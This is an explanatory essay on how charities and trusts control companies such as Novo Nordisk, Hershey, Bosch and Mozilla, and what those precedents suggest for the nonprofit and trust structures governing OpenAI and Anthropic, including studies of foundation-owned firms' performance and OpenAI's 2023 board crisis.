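# Foundation-owned and mission-controlled companies as precedents for governing AI labs

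## How a charity or trust controls a company

Charities, foundations and trusts have controlled large commercial companies for more than a century. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the Danish company that makes Ozempic and Wegovy. A trust for a children's school in Pennsylvania controls the Hershey chocolate company. Foundations also control Ikea, Carlsberg and Rolex. These are ordinary businesses in most respects, and some have shares that anyone can buy, but an organisation with no owners of its own has the final say over who runs them.

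Interest in these companies has grown because two leading AI developers now use versions of the same arrangement. A nonprofit appoints the directors of OpenAI, and a trust elects most of the directors of Anthropic. Both developers present this as a way of holding the business to its mission, and writers on AI governance cite the older companies as evidence that it will or won't work. These precedents are easy to misread because "a foundation owns it" can describe several quite different arrangements.

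### Money, votes, and who picks the voters

Nonprofit control means that a charity, foundation or trust decides who runs a company. The law professors Eldar and Ørberg list the usual means of control in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*: a majority of the votes, the power to appoint the board, or another mechanism that lets the nonprofit direct the firm's main decisions. The nonprofit may want income to spend on charitable work elsewhere (an income-generating company), or it may want the business itself to serve its mission (a socially oriented company).

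A nonprofit can make a great deal of money, but it may not pay its surplus to the people who control it. Lawyers call this rule the non-distribution constraint. The directors of the Novo Nordisk Foundation cannot vote themselves a dividend, however well Novo Nordisk's drugs sell. A nonprofit also has no shareholders to elect its board, so many nonprofits have a self-perpetuating board, whose members choose their own successors. A nonprofit with no owners that holds a controlling stake in a company is an enterprise foundation, which some writers call an "industrial foundation".

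In a company with a single class of share, whoever owns 28% of the stock collects 28% of the dividends and casts 28% of the votes. Nonprofit control usually breaks that link, so it helps to ask separately who receives the profits (cash-flow rights), who votes (voting rights), and who chooses the people who vote. The four companies that come up most often in the AI debate give these answers:

| Company | Who receives the profits | Who votes | Who chooses the voters |
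|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk (medicines) | Novo Nordisk Foundation, about 28%; outside investors, the rest | Novo Nordisk Foundation, about 77% | The foundation's board picks most of its own members; employees elect some |
| Hershey (chocolate) | Hershey Trust, about 28%; outside investors, the rest | Hershey Trust, about 80% | The trust's directors pick their successors |
| Robert Bosch (car parts, appliances) | Robert Bosch Stiftung, a charity, about 94% | Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand KG, a separate partnership, 93% | The partners pick new partners |
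| Mozilla Corporation (the Firefox browser) | Mozilla Foundation, all | Mozilla Foundation, all | The foundation's board picks its own members |

Here and below, an "outside investor" is anyone other than the controlling nonprofit who has a financial stake in the company. Novo Nordisk and Hershey have many outside investors, while Mozilla Corporation has none. In all four companies, the people who cast the deciding votes mostly choose their own replacements. No investor, customer or pupil can vote them out, so something else has to keep them to their purpose, usually the law and whoever enforces it.

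### How 28% of the money becomes 77% of the votes

Novo Nordisk has two classes of shares, and an A share carries ten times as many votes as a B share of the same face value. Through a wholly owned holding company, the Novo Nordisk Foundation owns all the A shares, which do not trade. It also owns a few of the B shares, which trade on stock exchanges in Copenhagen and New York.

Take every 100 kroner of the company's share capital. About 24 are A shares and 76 are B shares. The Foundation owns the 24 and about 4 of the 76, which makes 28. Counting ten votes for each krone of A shares and one for each krone of B shares:

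- the Foundation's votes: (24 × 10) + (4 × 1) = 244
- all votes: (24 × 10) + (76 × 1) = 316
- the Foundation's share: 244 ÷ 316, or about 77%

An investor who bought every other share in the company would own 72% of it and lose every vote.

A foundation whose shares carry ten votes each can keep control of a company with as little as about 9% of the capital. Suppose it holds only ten-vote shares, making up a fraction *x* of the capital, and outsiders hold the rest in one-vote shares. The foundation keeps its majority as long as 10*x* is greater than 1 − *x*, or *x* is greater than one eleventh. Novo Nordisk could roughly triple its B shares, selling all the new ones to outsiders, before the Foundation lost control. This room to issue shares matters for any company that needs a lot of outside capital. However, a foundation of this kind can't give up its financial stake entirely while keeping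 control, because the votes and the dividends are attached to the same shares.

Hershey works the same way. The Trust owns 28% of the shares, but nearly all of its shares carry ten votes each, while everyone else's carry one, so it has just under 80% of the votes.

Bosch is different because its charity, Robert Bosch Stiftung, owns almost all the capital but has no votes, which people who cite Bosch as a charity-controlled company tend to omit. The votes belong to Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand KG, a partnership with almost no financial stake, and the Bosch family holds most of the remaining capital and votes. The people who can dismiss Bosch's managers are therefore not the ones who receive its profits and give them away. Eldar and Ørberg describe a similar split at Patagonia, the American clothing company, where a tax-exempt nonprofit receives the profits and spends them on environmental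 causes, while a perpetual purpose trust (a trust that serves a purpose and need not have any named beneficiary) runs the company. Patagonia chose this split for tax reasons, since the nonprofit owes no income tax on profits from a business that it does not actively manage.

The Mozilla Foundation owns all of Mozilla Corporation and appoints its board, much as any parent company would with a subsidiary, so it needs no special arrangements to control the company.

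### Why Denmark has many and the United States few

A founder who gives shares to a Danish foundation cannot take them back. The foundation has no members or shareholders, so nobody can inherit it, buy it or wind it up for the proceeds. Danish law expressly allows such a foundation to hold a controlling stake in a business, under the supervision of a public authority. Some founders also made control of the company part of the foundation's purpose. Eldar and Ørberg note that the Carlsberg Foundation's charter requires it to keep control of particular businesses alongside its charitable work. Its board therefore cannot sell them and invest in an index fund instead. European law requires fairly little of the foundation. It must ensure that it receives reasonable income from the company, and it must make reasonable distributions to its cause.

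American law took nearly the opposite course. In 1965 the US Treasury reported to Congress that donors were using foundations to keep control of companies they had also invested in, and the Tax Reform Act of 1969 followed. Under the Act, a private foundation that holds more than 20% of a business and fails to sell the excess in time faces a tax of up to 200% of the excess's value. The tax is high enough to work as a ban, and it would apply to a foundation on the Danish pattern, whose endowment is one family's company.

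The rule applies to private foundations. Broadly, a private foundation is a tax-exempt nonprofit that gets most of its money from one donor or a small group, and that is not a hospital, a university or some other public charity. Eldar and Ørberg describe two exceptions to the rule. One, named after the food company Newman's Own, allows a foundation to keep a business if it owns 100% of it and the business hands over all its net operating income. The other allows investments that further the foundation's charitable purpose and that it would not have made for the income. Neither exception is much use to a company that wants to raise capital from ordinary investors while a foundation keeps control.

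The easier option is to be a nonprofit other than a private foundation, since other nonprofits face few limits on controlling a business. Mozilla, Hershey and OpenAI all do this. The Mozilla Foundation is a public charity. Some writers say Congress let the Hershey Trust keep its stake because it held it before 1969, while Eldar and Ørberg class the Trust as a supporting organisation, a kind of charity that exists to support another one, here the Milton Hershey School. Eldar and Ørberg's explanation is better, because the relief for old holdings is for private foundations. A supporting organisation is not a private foundation, so the Trust did not need that relief.

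When OpenAI's nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation in October 2025, some commentators guessed that it had become a private foundation. The tax scholar Ellen Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* why it still qualifies as a public charity.

### OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. It took its present form when it reorganised its shares on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests.

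OpenAI's *Our structure* reports that the Foundation came out of the reorganisation with 26% of the shares, Microsoft with roughly 27%, and employees and other investors with 47%. The Foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The New York Times has since obtained the Foundation's tax filing, and the excerpt in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) puts its holdings at the end of 2025 at about $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares. Its grants that year came to about $41 million. At that valuation, the six percentage points by which the Foundation exceeds the 20% line are worth about $32 billion, so it matters a good deal whether Aprill is right.

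Microsoft has a larger financial stake in OpenAI Group than the Foundation does, but votes are not allocated by stake. The Foundation holds a special class of share, Class N, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI describes its powers. The Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. It can also remove them, but the memorandum does not call that power "sole". Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, reads this as a non-exclusive right, which means others may also be able to remove directors.

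The company also needs the Foundation's approval to change its stated mission, to sell its material assets as a whole, or, outside a few cases such as acquisitions, to issue new stock that carries a vote on directors. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, which is stricter than the balancing normally expected of a public benefit corporation.

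The OpenAI Foundation's control lasts for as long as it keeps its Class N stock. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, pointed out that it could sell its entire 26% stake and still control the board, so nothing in the structure obliges it to keep a financial interest in how the company does. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which holds control through A shares, would lose its voting majority if its stake fell below around 9%.

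The weak point is the overlap between the two boards. At the time of the reorganisation, the Foundation had eight directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, and seven of them also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. The eighth, Zico Kolter, chairs the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. OpenAI committed to having a second director serve only on the Foundation's board within a year. Even so, most of the Foundation's directors have a personal stake in any decision to replace the company's board, because they sit on it.

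### Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too, but no charity owns a large part of it. Its safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, which gave the trustees a special class of share that let them elect a gradually increasing number of directors. Under that design, the trustees also elect their own successors, as in the older foundations.

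The company has since gone public. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that it had closed an offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion of stock. The terms on which outsiders bought in are in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, supplies some further detail on the five classes of stock:

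| Class | Who holds it | Share of profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (a single share) | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
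| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders (a single share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote, including elections for the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |

The Trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and no vote on general shareholder business. Its one power is to appoint and remove most of the board. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, noted from the same filing that trustees do not manage the company or set its strategy. The Bosch partnership is the closest precedent among the older companies, since it also votes with a negligible stake. But it holds 93% of all the votes, whereas at Anthropic the founders hold the majority on general matters. By Lichtenberg's figures, the seven founders own roughly a tenth of the company.

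Under Delaware law, the board and the shareholders must both approve a merger or a change to the company's charter. Directors the Trust has chosen could therefore still block either one, but they could not carry it out if the founders opposed it.

The balance may shift over time because the founders' special share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their holding company for 90 days, while the Trust's share has no expiry date. As of late October 2026, the Trust had one empty seat and four trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs.

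It is less clear how secure the Trust's one power is in the meantime. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees to overrule the Trust if they act together. If so, the trustees control the board only as long as the people they oversee do not unite against them. Novo Nordisk's managers and staff have no comparable way to overrule the foundation that controls the company.

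## The case that charitable owners can run successful companies

According to agency theory, a company like Novo Nordisk ought to be badly run. The theory, a standard one in economics, deals with what goes wrong when one person manages a business for someone else. Managers who spend other people's money may tolerate waste, or expand the company because they want to run a bigger one. In an ordinary company, a large shareholder has a reason to stop them, since the shareholder loses money if they are lazy. If the share price falls far enough, an outsider can also buy the company and dismiss the managers.

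Enterprise foundations remove most of these checks. A foundation's directors gain little by watching the company's managers closely because of the non-distribution constraint, and no one can take over the company without the directors' consent. The economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen, who set out much of the theory in the 1980s, added that nonprofits have trouble raising capital. A foundation that wants to keep control must limit how many shares its company sells, so the company may pass up investments that its rivals would make. In *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, Schröder and Thomsen (2025) use these arguments to predict that foundation-owned companies will earn less than their peers and be worth less.

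Henry Hansmann, a law professor at Yale, and Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School studied foundation-owned companies in Denmark and found that they were about as profitable as other companies, even though the foundations' directors had weak financial incentives. *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013) reports that the average foundation director earned little more than $13,000 a year, about a third of what listed companies paid, and that none of it depended on results. Hansmann and Thomsen argue that every kind of owner has weaknesses, so a foundation only has to be no worse than the alternatives. Families quarrel and appoint incompetent heirs, and when thousands of investors hold a few shares each, none of them has much reason to supervise the managers.

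Foundation ownership might also help a company do better. An owner intent on profit may be tempted to cheat customers who can't judge what they are buying, and a foundation has less to gain from that. Thomsen (2018), in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, adds that directors may want the company to prosper even if they aren't paid for its success, because success brings them prestige and gives them more to donate. An owner that never sells can also wait a long time for returns on research. These arguments and Fama and Jensen's are all plausible, so settling the question requires evidence from actual companies.

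### What the comparisons found

Most studies compare return on assets, which is a company's yearly profit divided by the value of everything it owns. A company that makes $7 million on $100 million of assets has a return of 7%. Researchers usually use profit before interest and tax, so that the figure reflects how well the business runs rather than how much it has borrowed.

Thomsen published an early comparison in 1996, using a sample from the 300 largest non-financial companies in Denmark between 1982 and 1992. According to his later review, he found no significant difference in return on assets or sales growth among foundation-owned, family-owned and investor-owned companies. The foundation-owned companies made more profit on each krone of sales but had lower sales for each krone of assets. They also relied less on debt and had steadier earnings.

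That sample left out small companies. In 2014, Christa Børsting and colleagues looked at all of Denmark's foundation-owned companies from 2000 to 2012 and found that, overall, they had a lower return on assets than other companies. The large ones had higher returns than other large companies, but the small ones had lower returns than other small companies. Because the large ones do most of the business, the group has higher returns than other companies when each company is weighted by size. The result for large companies is more relevant to OpenAI or Anthropic, but it should be interpreted with some care, since a company that does well for long enough becomes large.

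Børsting and colleagues also found that foundation-owned companies grew by 4.8% a year, compared with 6.7% for other companies. Over twelve years, a company would grow by about 75% at the lower rate and nearly 120% at the higher one. Thomsen suggests that foundations avoid acquisitions that would dilute their control and are reluctant to borrow to pay for them. Slower growth is the part of agency theory's prediction that has the most support, and the part that should most worry an AI developer, which may need to raise tens of billions of dollars to keep up with its competitors.

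The German evidence is less favourable. Draheim and Franke (2017), in *Foundation owned firms*, compared 164 foundation-owned companies with 757 others of similar size in the same industries, using accounts from 2003 to 2012. The median return on assets was 6.7% for the foundations' companies and 7.5% for the rest. The difference was not statistically significant for the whole group, but it was for companies owned by charitable foundations, as opposed to those that support the founder's family. The foundations' companies also had returns that varied less from year to year. When Draheim and Franke divided each company's return above the risk-free rate by its volatility, the disadvantage was no longer significant.

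They think the explanation lies with employees. The foundation-owned companies spent more on staff relative to their sales, although they did not pay higher wages and were no slower to cut jobs when sales fell. If a foundation tolerates a larger workforce than an investor would, whoever receives the profits gets less, but the founder may well have wanted this. One weakness of the study is that it includes companies in which the foundation held as little as 2% of the votes or capital. Foundations had a voting majority in 112 of the 164 companies.

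The most favourable results come from Schröder and Thomsen, who looked beyond northern Europe. They studied 296 listed companies from 2001 to 2020, a total of 4,466 firm-years (one firm-year is one company observed for one year). Foundations controlled 97 of the companies, meaning that a foundation was the largest owner and held at least 20% of the votes. The researchers matched these 97 by industry and size with companies owned by families or investors, then adjusted for differences such as age, debt and sales growth.

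Besides return on assets, they used Tobin's q, which is the stock-market value of a company's shares plus its debt, divided by the value of its assets in the accounts. A company with a q of 1.5 is worth half as much again as the assets on its books, usually because investors expect it to use them well. The estimated advantages for foundation control were:

| Measure | Regression coefficients | What they mean |
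|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | 0.0239 and 0.0275 | 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points more profit a year |
| Tobin's q | 0.507 and 0.536 | About $50 million more in market value per $100 million of assets |

These profits are measured before depreciation, so their levels are not comparable with the German ones. When Schröder and Thomsen estimated the effect at different points in the distribution instead of on average, the advantage in Tobin's q shrank from 0.5 to between 0.065 and 0.14, which suggests that a few very highly valued companies account for much of the average advantage. The advantage in return on assets also shrank, but only to about 1.5 percentage points.

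These studies make it hard to believe that foundation control ruins companies, but they don't establish that it improves them. The differences in performance are mostly modest, and their direction varies by country and company size.

There is less evidence about survival. Thomsen writes that foundation-owned companies survive longer, citing work with Børsting and others. We would expect this even if they were no better run, because many companies disappear when they are bought, and a foundation can refuse to sell. Long survival is therefore weak evidence of good management, though it does show that foundation ownership protects a company's independence, which is what most founders wanted from it.

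### Does a stock-market listing help?

Studies disagree on whether foundation-owned companies do better when outside investors, who will complain if profits fall, own some of the shares. Hansmann and Thomsen compared foundation-owned companies in Denmark and Sweden with listed Nordic companies between 2003 and 2009, and found that the listed foundation-owned companies did better than their peers while the unlisted ones did worse. But among the foundation-owned companies that Schröder and Thomsen studied, the listed ones invested less than the private ones and had a return on assets 3.4 percentage points lower. Schröder and Thomsen suspect that outside shareholders press for quick earnings.

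Draheim and Franke report an odder pattern in Germany, where listing and foundation ownership were each associated with weaker results, but companies with both showed neither disadvantage. None of this evidence is conclusive, partly because companies don't list at random. Strong companies find it easier to sell shares, and companies that need money have more reason to.

### Managerial distance

If foundations on average do about as well as other owners, some of them must be doing rather better than others. Hansmann and Thomsen tried to find out why by comparing 113 Danish companies, all under foundation control, over the years 2003 to 2008. They scored each one for "managerial distance", meaning how separately the foundation and its company are governed. A company could get up to six points:

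| Feature | One point if |
|---|---|
| Board separation | No more than two members of the foundation's board also sit on the company's board |
| Outside ownership | The foundation owns less than 100% of the share capital |
| Listed shares | The remaining shares trade on a stock exchange |
| Multiple companies | The foundation owns more than one company |
| Physical separation | The foundation and the company have different addresses |
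| Charitable purpose | The foundation's charter states a general charitable purpose |

Each extra point went with a return on assets about one percentage point higher, a large difference given an average of around 5%. Board separation mattered most, adding roughly two percentage points by itself, followed by outside ownership. A charitable purpose made no clear difference. Profits were highest where the boards shared one or two people rather than none, presumably because the foundation then knew what was happening at the company.

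Separating the two boards makes the foundation's board act like an owner because people who sit on both are supervising themselves. They hear the managers' side of every question, and they are unlikely to condemn a plan as foundation directors after approving it as company directors. Someone who sits only on the foundation's board sees the company from outside, as the source of money for its grants. Hansmann and Thomsen call such directors "virtual owners" because they receive information much as a profit-seeking investor would.

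The data on chief executive turnover fit this account. Each extra point of distance between foundation and company nearly doubled the odds that the company would change its chief executive in a given year, and at high-distance companies the change was more likely when profits were poor. At companies with no distance, poor profits had no significant effect on whether the chief executive stayed, which is the failure agency theory describes.

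Profitable companies might find it easier to list their shares or set up a separate office. To test this, Hansmann and Thomsen calculated 1998 distance scores for 84 companies. Distance in 1998 was associated with profits in 2003–2008, but profits in 1998 did not predict later distance, which is some evidence that distance comes first. But the effect became small and statistically insignificant when they left out every company with outside shareholders. The finding may therefore be weak evidence about a company like Mozilla Corporation, which its foundation owns outright.

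*The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018), a later version of the work, uses 110 companies and renames the measure a "Foundation Governance Index". It is more cautious about the cause. The directors of a well-separated foundation may judge the company more objectively or identify more strongly with the founder's wishes, and the data don't show which.

Danish law used to require that more than half the directors of a foundation that owned a bank also sit on the bank's board. Some of these banks failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks. Critics partly blamed passive owners, and parliament dropped the requirement. Most directors of OpenAI's foundation also sit on the company's board, so the foundation would get no point for board separation.

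### Novo Nordisk and Wellcome

Admirers of the model mention Novo Nordisk more than any other company. Schröder and Thomsen cite its rank as Europe's second most valuable company and its pioneering work on weight-loss drugs. Those drugs imitate GLP-1, a gut hormone that prompts the body to release insulin and reduces appetite. Novo Nordisk's scientists began working on them in the early 1990s. European regulators approved its first GLP-1 drug, Victoza, for diabetes in 2009, and American regulators approved Wegovy for obesity in 2021.

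Having an owner that nobody could buy out probably made it easier for Novo Nordisk to wait that long. But Eli Lilly, an American competitor that no foundation controls, was selling a GLP-1 drug with a partner in 2005, four years before Victoza, so ordinary companies can evidently be this patient too.

The events of 2025 are better evidence of how a foundation behaves as an owner. Novo Nordisk's shares had lost more than half their value since mid-2024, as it lost customers to Lilly's newer drugs. In May the company announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave. In October the chairman, Helge Lund, and the other independent directors said they would leave too, because the foundation wanted a more thorough change of board than they would accept. In November shareholders elected the foundation's own chairman, Lars Rebien Sørensen, to replace Lund. The result was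 certain because the foundation held 77% of the votes.

The foundation removed the company's leadership faster than scattered shareholders usually manage to. The simplest version of agency theory predicts otherwise, because nobody on the foundation's board stood to gain personally from a higher share price. The foundation could, however, see the share price falling, a signal Mozilla's foundation would not have. The same man now also chairs both boards, so the foundation is less distant from the company than it was. By Hansmann and Thomsen's reasoning, that makes it harder for the foundation to judge the next set of managers, one of whom its own chairman chose.

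The Wellcome Trust in Britain also controlled a successful drug company, Wellcome, which developed AZT, the first drug to work against HIV. But in 1995 the Trust agreed to sell its shares to Glaxo, and Wellcome became part of a larger company. Thomsen notes that people justified the merger partly by saying it was in the company's own interest. The Trust is now a purely charitable foundation and one of the main private funders of research in Britain.

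Wellcome's charity did not need the company to flourish. A foundation that wants income can get it from a varied portfolio, with less risk that a single failed drug will wipe out its grants. As Eldar and Ørberg point out, these companies' good financial results do not explain why a charity would want to control one.

### How far the evidence goes

Foundation-owned companies may have been better than average before any foundation owned them, because founders choose this form of ownership and a founder whose company is failing has little to give. Schröder and Thomsen accept that the choice is not random, but they doubt that it explains their results. The foundations in their sample had held their stakes for 44 years on average, and no founder can foresee profits that far ahead. They also found stronger results among foundations that had owned their companies for more than 45 years. This is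 a fair answer to the concern about founders' foresight, but a weaker one to the concern about survivorship bias, since a company that did badly under a foundation may have failed or changed hands before anyone could study it.

A more direct test is to follow companies through a change of ownership. Thomsen describes a 2015 working paper in which he and a colleague compared companies that moved to foundation ownership with similar companies that did not, and found no significant effect on performance. This is evidence against both agency theory's warning and a gain of two or three percentage points. The evidence from share prices is slightly less favorable to foundations. Achleitner and colleagues studied 52 announcements in Germany and found that investors reacted well when foundations reduced their stakes, though they did not react significantly badly to increases.

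Foundation governance can also go wrong in ways that don't show up in the Danish averages. In Italy, foundations came to own many of the banks after a 1990 law, and local politicians dominated their boards. Thomsen cites an International Monetary Fund study that found these banks had more bad loans and less core capital than others. The only American study that Hansmann and Thomsen discuss, by Robert Sitkoff and Jonathan Klick, used share-price movements around a single event at Hershey to argue that the trust's control was inefficient. Hansmann and Thomsen reply that Hershey's shares beat the industry and the wider market over the surrounding four years. Even if they did, the company could still have been worth less than it would have been under another owner.

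Enterprise foundations also fund much of this research. Schröder and Thomsen thank the Carlsberg, Lundbeck and William Demant foundations, among others, and Thomsen acknowledges separate funding from the Novo Nordisk Foundation. He is also an author of most of the Danish studies. There is no sign that he hides unfavorable results, and his own group found that small foundation-owned companies lag behind. Still, more research by people with no connection to the foundations would be reassuring, especially as Draheim and Franke's German results are less favorable.

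The larger limitation is that the financial studies measure financial performance, through return on assets and Tobin's q, so they cannot show whether a foundation would give up profit for its purpose when the two conflict. Other research examines these companies' environmental and social records.

This matters for people who propose the model for OpenAI. After the company announced in May 2025 that its nonprofit would stay in control, the online publication The Elysian called the plan an interesting compromise, perhaps a good one, and listed Novo Nordisk, Bosch and the Guardian as companies with nonprofit-controlled boards. Bosch doesn't fit that description well, since its charity has no votes. Ørberg and Eldar make a similar comparison in an opinion article, which Copenhagen Business School's *New op-ed in Bloomberg Law on AI Governance and Role of Foundations* summarises. They think OpenAI's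 revised structure increasingly resembles a European enterprise foundation, with a profit-seeking company funding charitable work, while Anthropic's remains closer to its mission.

To the extent that the resemblance holds, the evidence should give OpenAI's investors some comfort, because companies controlled by charities are not normally badly managed. But *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), a paper critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic, raises a different worry, which is that the two companies take billions of dollars from investors and then let self-appointed people decide how much profit to sacrifice for the mission. The Danish studies offer little guidance on that, because the foundations in them mostly wanted their companies to make money.

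## The case that the famous examples served a different purpose

The Wellcome Trust now spreads its money over many investments, and under American law, charities are generally expected to do the same. Eldar and Ørberg think that a charity might still want to control a company for two different reasons, and that admirers of foundation-owned companies tend to confuse the two.

### Money or mission

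A charity may control a company simply to have a dependable income. Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg sell things that people buy in good times and bad. When stock markets fall, a charity with a varied portfolio receives smaller dividends and can sell its shares only at low prices. A charity that controls a profitable company can still have it pay a dividend. In 2024 Novo Nordisk's market value fell sharply, but its profit rose by 21%. The Novo Nordisk Foundation took in about $0.8 billion that year from the company and the Foundation's other investments, and made grants of about $1.2 billion.

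This explanation fits some companies better than others. Eldar and Ørberg's list of income-generating companies includes the shipping line Maersk and the car-parts maker Mahle, and profits in both industries rise and fall with the economy. But their main argument requires only that the charity wants money from the company, not that it has chosen the safest way to get it.

Alternatively, the charity may want the business to do something that a profit-seeking owner would be tempted to drop. Greyston Bakery, an American company owned by a foundation, hires people without interviews or background checks so that former prisoners and others whom employers usually reject can find work. Other socially oriented companies promise to meet environmental or safety standards that the law doesn't require. A charity could try to do these things itself, but running a large commercial business may endanger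 its tax exemption, and a charity can't sell shares to raise money.

Eldar and Ørberg distinguish the two kinds by whether the company has a social mission of its own. They find none at Novo Nordisk, Bosch or Hershey, whose profits pay for medical research, public welfare and a school. Mozilla, Anthropic and OpenAI before its 2025 restructuring have such a mission, so they count as socially oriented.

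Suppose a new drug would bring Novo Nordisk an extra $1 billion in profit. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's 28% share would give it $280 million to give away, and the other shareholders would gain $720 million, so both would want the drug. Now suppose an AI company could make the same $1 billion by releasing a model that its controlling foundation believes is dangerous. The investors would still want their $720 million, but the foundation's purpose would require it to refuse. The two companies could have identical voting and cash-flow rights, but only the AI company would have a serious conflict between its foundation and its investors.

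The two kinds of company also fail in different ways. An income-generating company fails its charity when the profits never reach anyone who needs them. This used to be common in Denmark, where a government survey found that 64.4% of enterprise foundations made no distributions in 1982. A socially oriented company fails through mission drift, when it chases profit and neglects its purpose. Good financial results can't rule this out, since a company that had abandoned an expensive mission would probably have them too.

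The categories overlap. Patagonia belongs to both, because its profits pay for conservation and the company is supposed to make clothes sustainably. Novo Nordisk is less clear-cut than Eldar and Ørberg's label suggests, since its foundation's purposes include supporting both the company's research and diabetes care in Danish hospitals. A successful diabetes drug serves these purposes and also makes money. The foundation might therefore put medicine before profit if the two conflicted, but the company's history gives us little evidence of whether it would.

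### Mozilla

Of the four companies that come up most often, Mozilla is the closest to an AI lab. The Mozilla Foundation, created in 2003, exists to keep the internet open and accessible, mainly through the Firefox browser. In 2005 it set up Mozilla Corporation as a taxable subsidiary, because search engines had begun to pay large sums to appear in Firefox and a tax-exempt charity can earn only limited amounts that way. Because the Foundation is the sole owner, no outside investor can demand a dividend or sell the company to a competitor.

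Mozilla nevertheless depends on one company for most of its money. Its audited accounts for 2023 show revenue of about $653 million, of which about $495 million was royalties, mainly from Google for making its search engine the default in Firefox. Eric Muhlheim, Mozilla's finance chief, testified in May 2025 in the American government's competition case against Google. He said that Firefox brought in about 90% of the corporation's revenue and that Google paid about 85% of that, and he warned that a ban on such payments could put Firefox out of business. A foundation that wants an open internet thus had to ask a court to let the dominant search company keep paying it. The judge allowed the payments to continue but barred exclusive deals.

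Firefox has meanwhile lost most of its users. According to StatCounter, which tracks web traffic, its share of browsing fell from nearly a third in late 2009 to between 2% and 3% in 2025. The corporation cut about 250 jobs in August 2020, roughly a quarter of its staff, and about 60 more in early 2024. It then bought Anonym, an advertising-technology company, in search of other income. Laura Chambers, Mozilla's chief executive at the time, acknowledged that not everyone in its community would welcome the move into advertising. The privacy group noyb filed a complaint because Firefox had turned on a tool for measuring advertisements without asking users. In December 2025 a new chief executive, Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, announced that Firefox would become an AI browser, with AI features that users could switch off.

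Foundation ownership probably helped Firefox keep Mozilla's own browser engine. Microsoft and Opera gave up theirs and adopted Google's, and an ordinary owner of Mozilla might well have done the same to save money. But the structure couldn't bring Firefox more users or bring Mozilla another customer willing to pay what Google pays. The non-distribution constraint didn't hold down salaries either. Critics often mention that Mitchell Baker, then chief executive, received about $6.9 million in 2022, after Firefox had been losing users for years.

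### The safety certifiers

Det Norske Veritas (DNV), in Norway, and Lloyd's Register, in Britain, inspect ships and industrial equipment and certify that they meet safety standards. A foundation owns each company outright. Their work is closer to AI safety than making chocolate is, but people who write about AI rarely mention them. Eldar and Ørberg class DNV as socially oriented because its purpose is to set high technical standards where regulation is weak. They put Lloyd's Register in both groups because its profits also fund its foundation's research and teaching on safety.

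The mission could conflict with profit here because shipowners pay for their own inspections, and a certifier that is too strict may lose customers to a more lenient one. European port inspectors, who publish the record of the ships each certifier has approved, have rated both companies highly. But they have also given high ratings to Bureau Veritas, a publicly traded French competitor, so the inspectors' scrutiny may do as much as foundation ownership to keep certifiers honest.

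### How OpenAI's board lost

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board fully controlled the company and had the legal right to dismiss him. OpenAI had told its investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft, which held 49% of the for-profit business and had committed up to $13 billion, learned of the decision moments beforehand.

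*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes how Altman returned five days later. Microsoft and other investors pressed the board to reinstate him. When a senior manager told the directors that they couldn't have a duty to let the company die, one director replied that destroying it could be consistent with the mission. On November 19 the board appointed another interim chief executive, and Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and his colleagues. The next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to follow him unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed their letter even though he had helped to remove Altman. The board gave way on November 22, and all but one of its members agreed to leave.

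This is Eldar and Ørberg's main example of what outside investors can do to a socially oriented company. OpenAI needed Microsoft's money, and Microsoft could hire OpenAI's staff to start a competing business, so the board's votes were of little use even though nobody outvoted it or took it to court. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, uses the same episode to show how much informal power an investor gains by supplying both capital and compute.

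This may not have been a fight between mission and profit. The board said it dismissed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Press reports described worries about safety and the speed of commercialisation, but also personal quarrels. An owner with no mission might also dismiss a chief executive it didn't trust.

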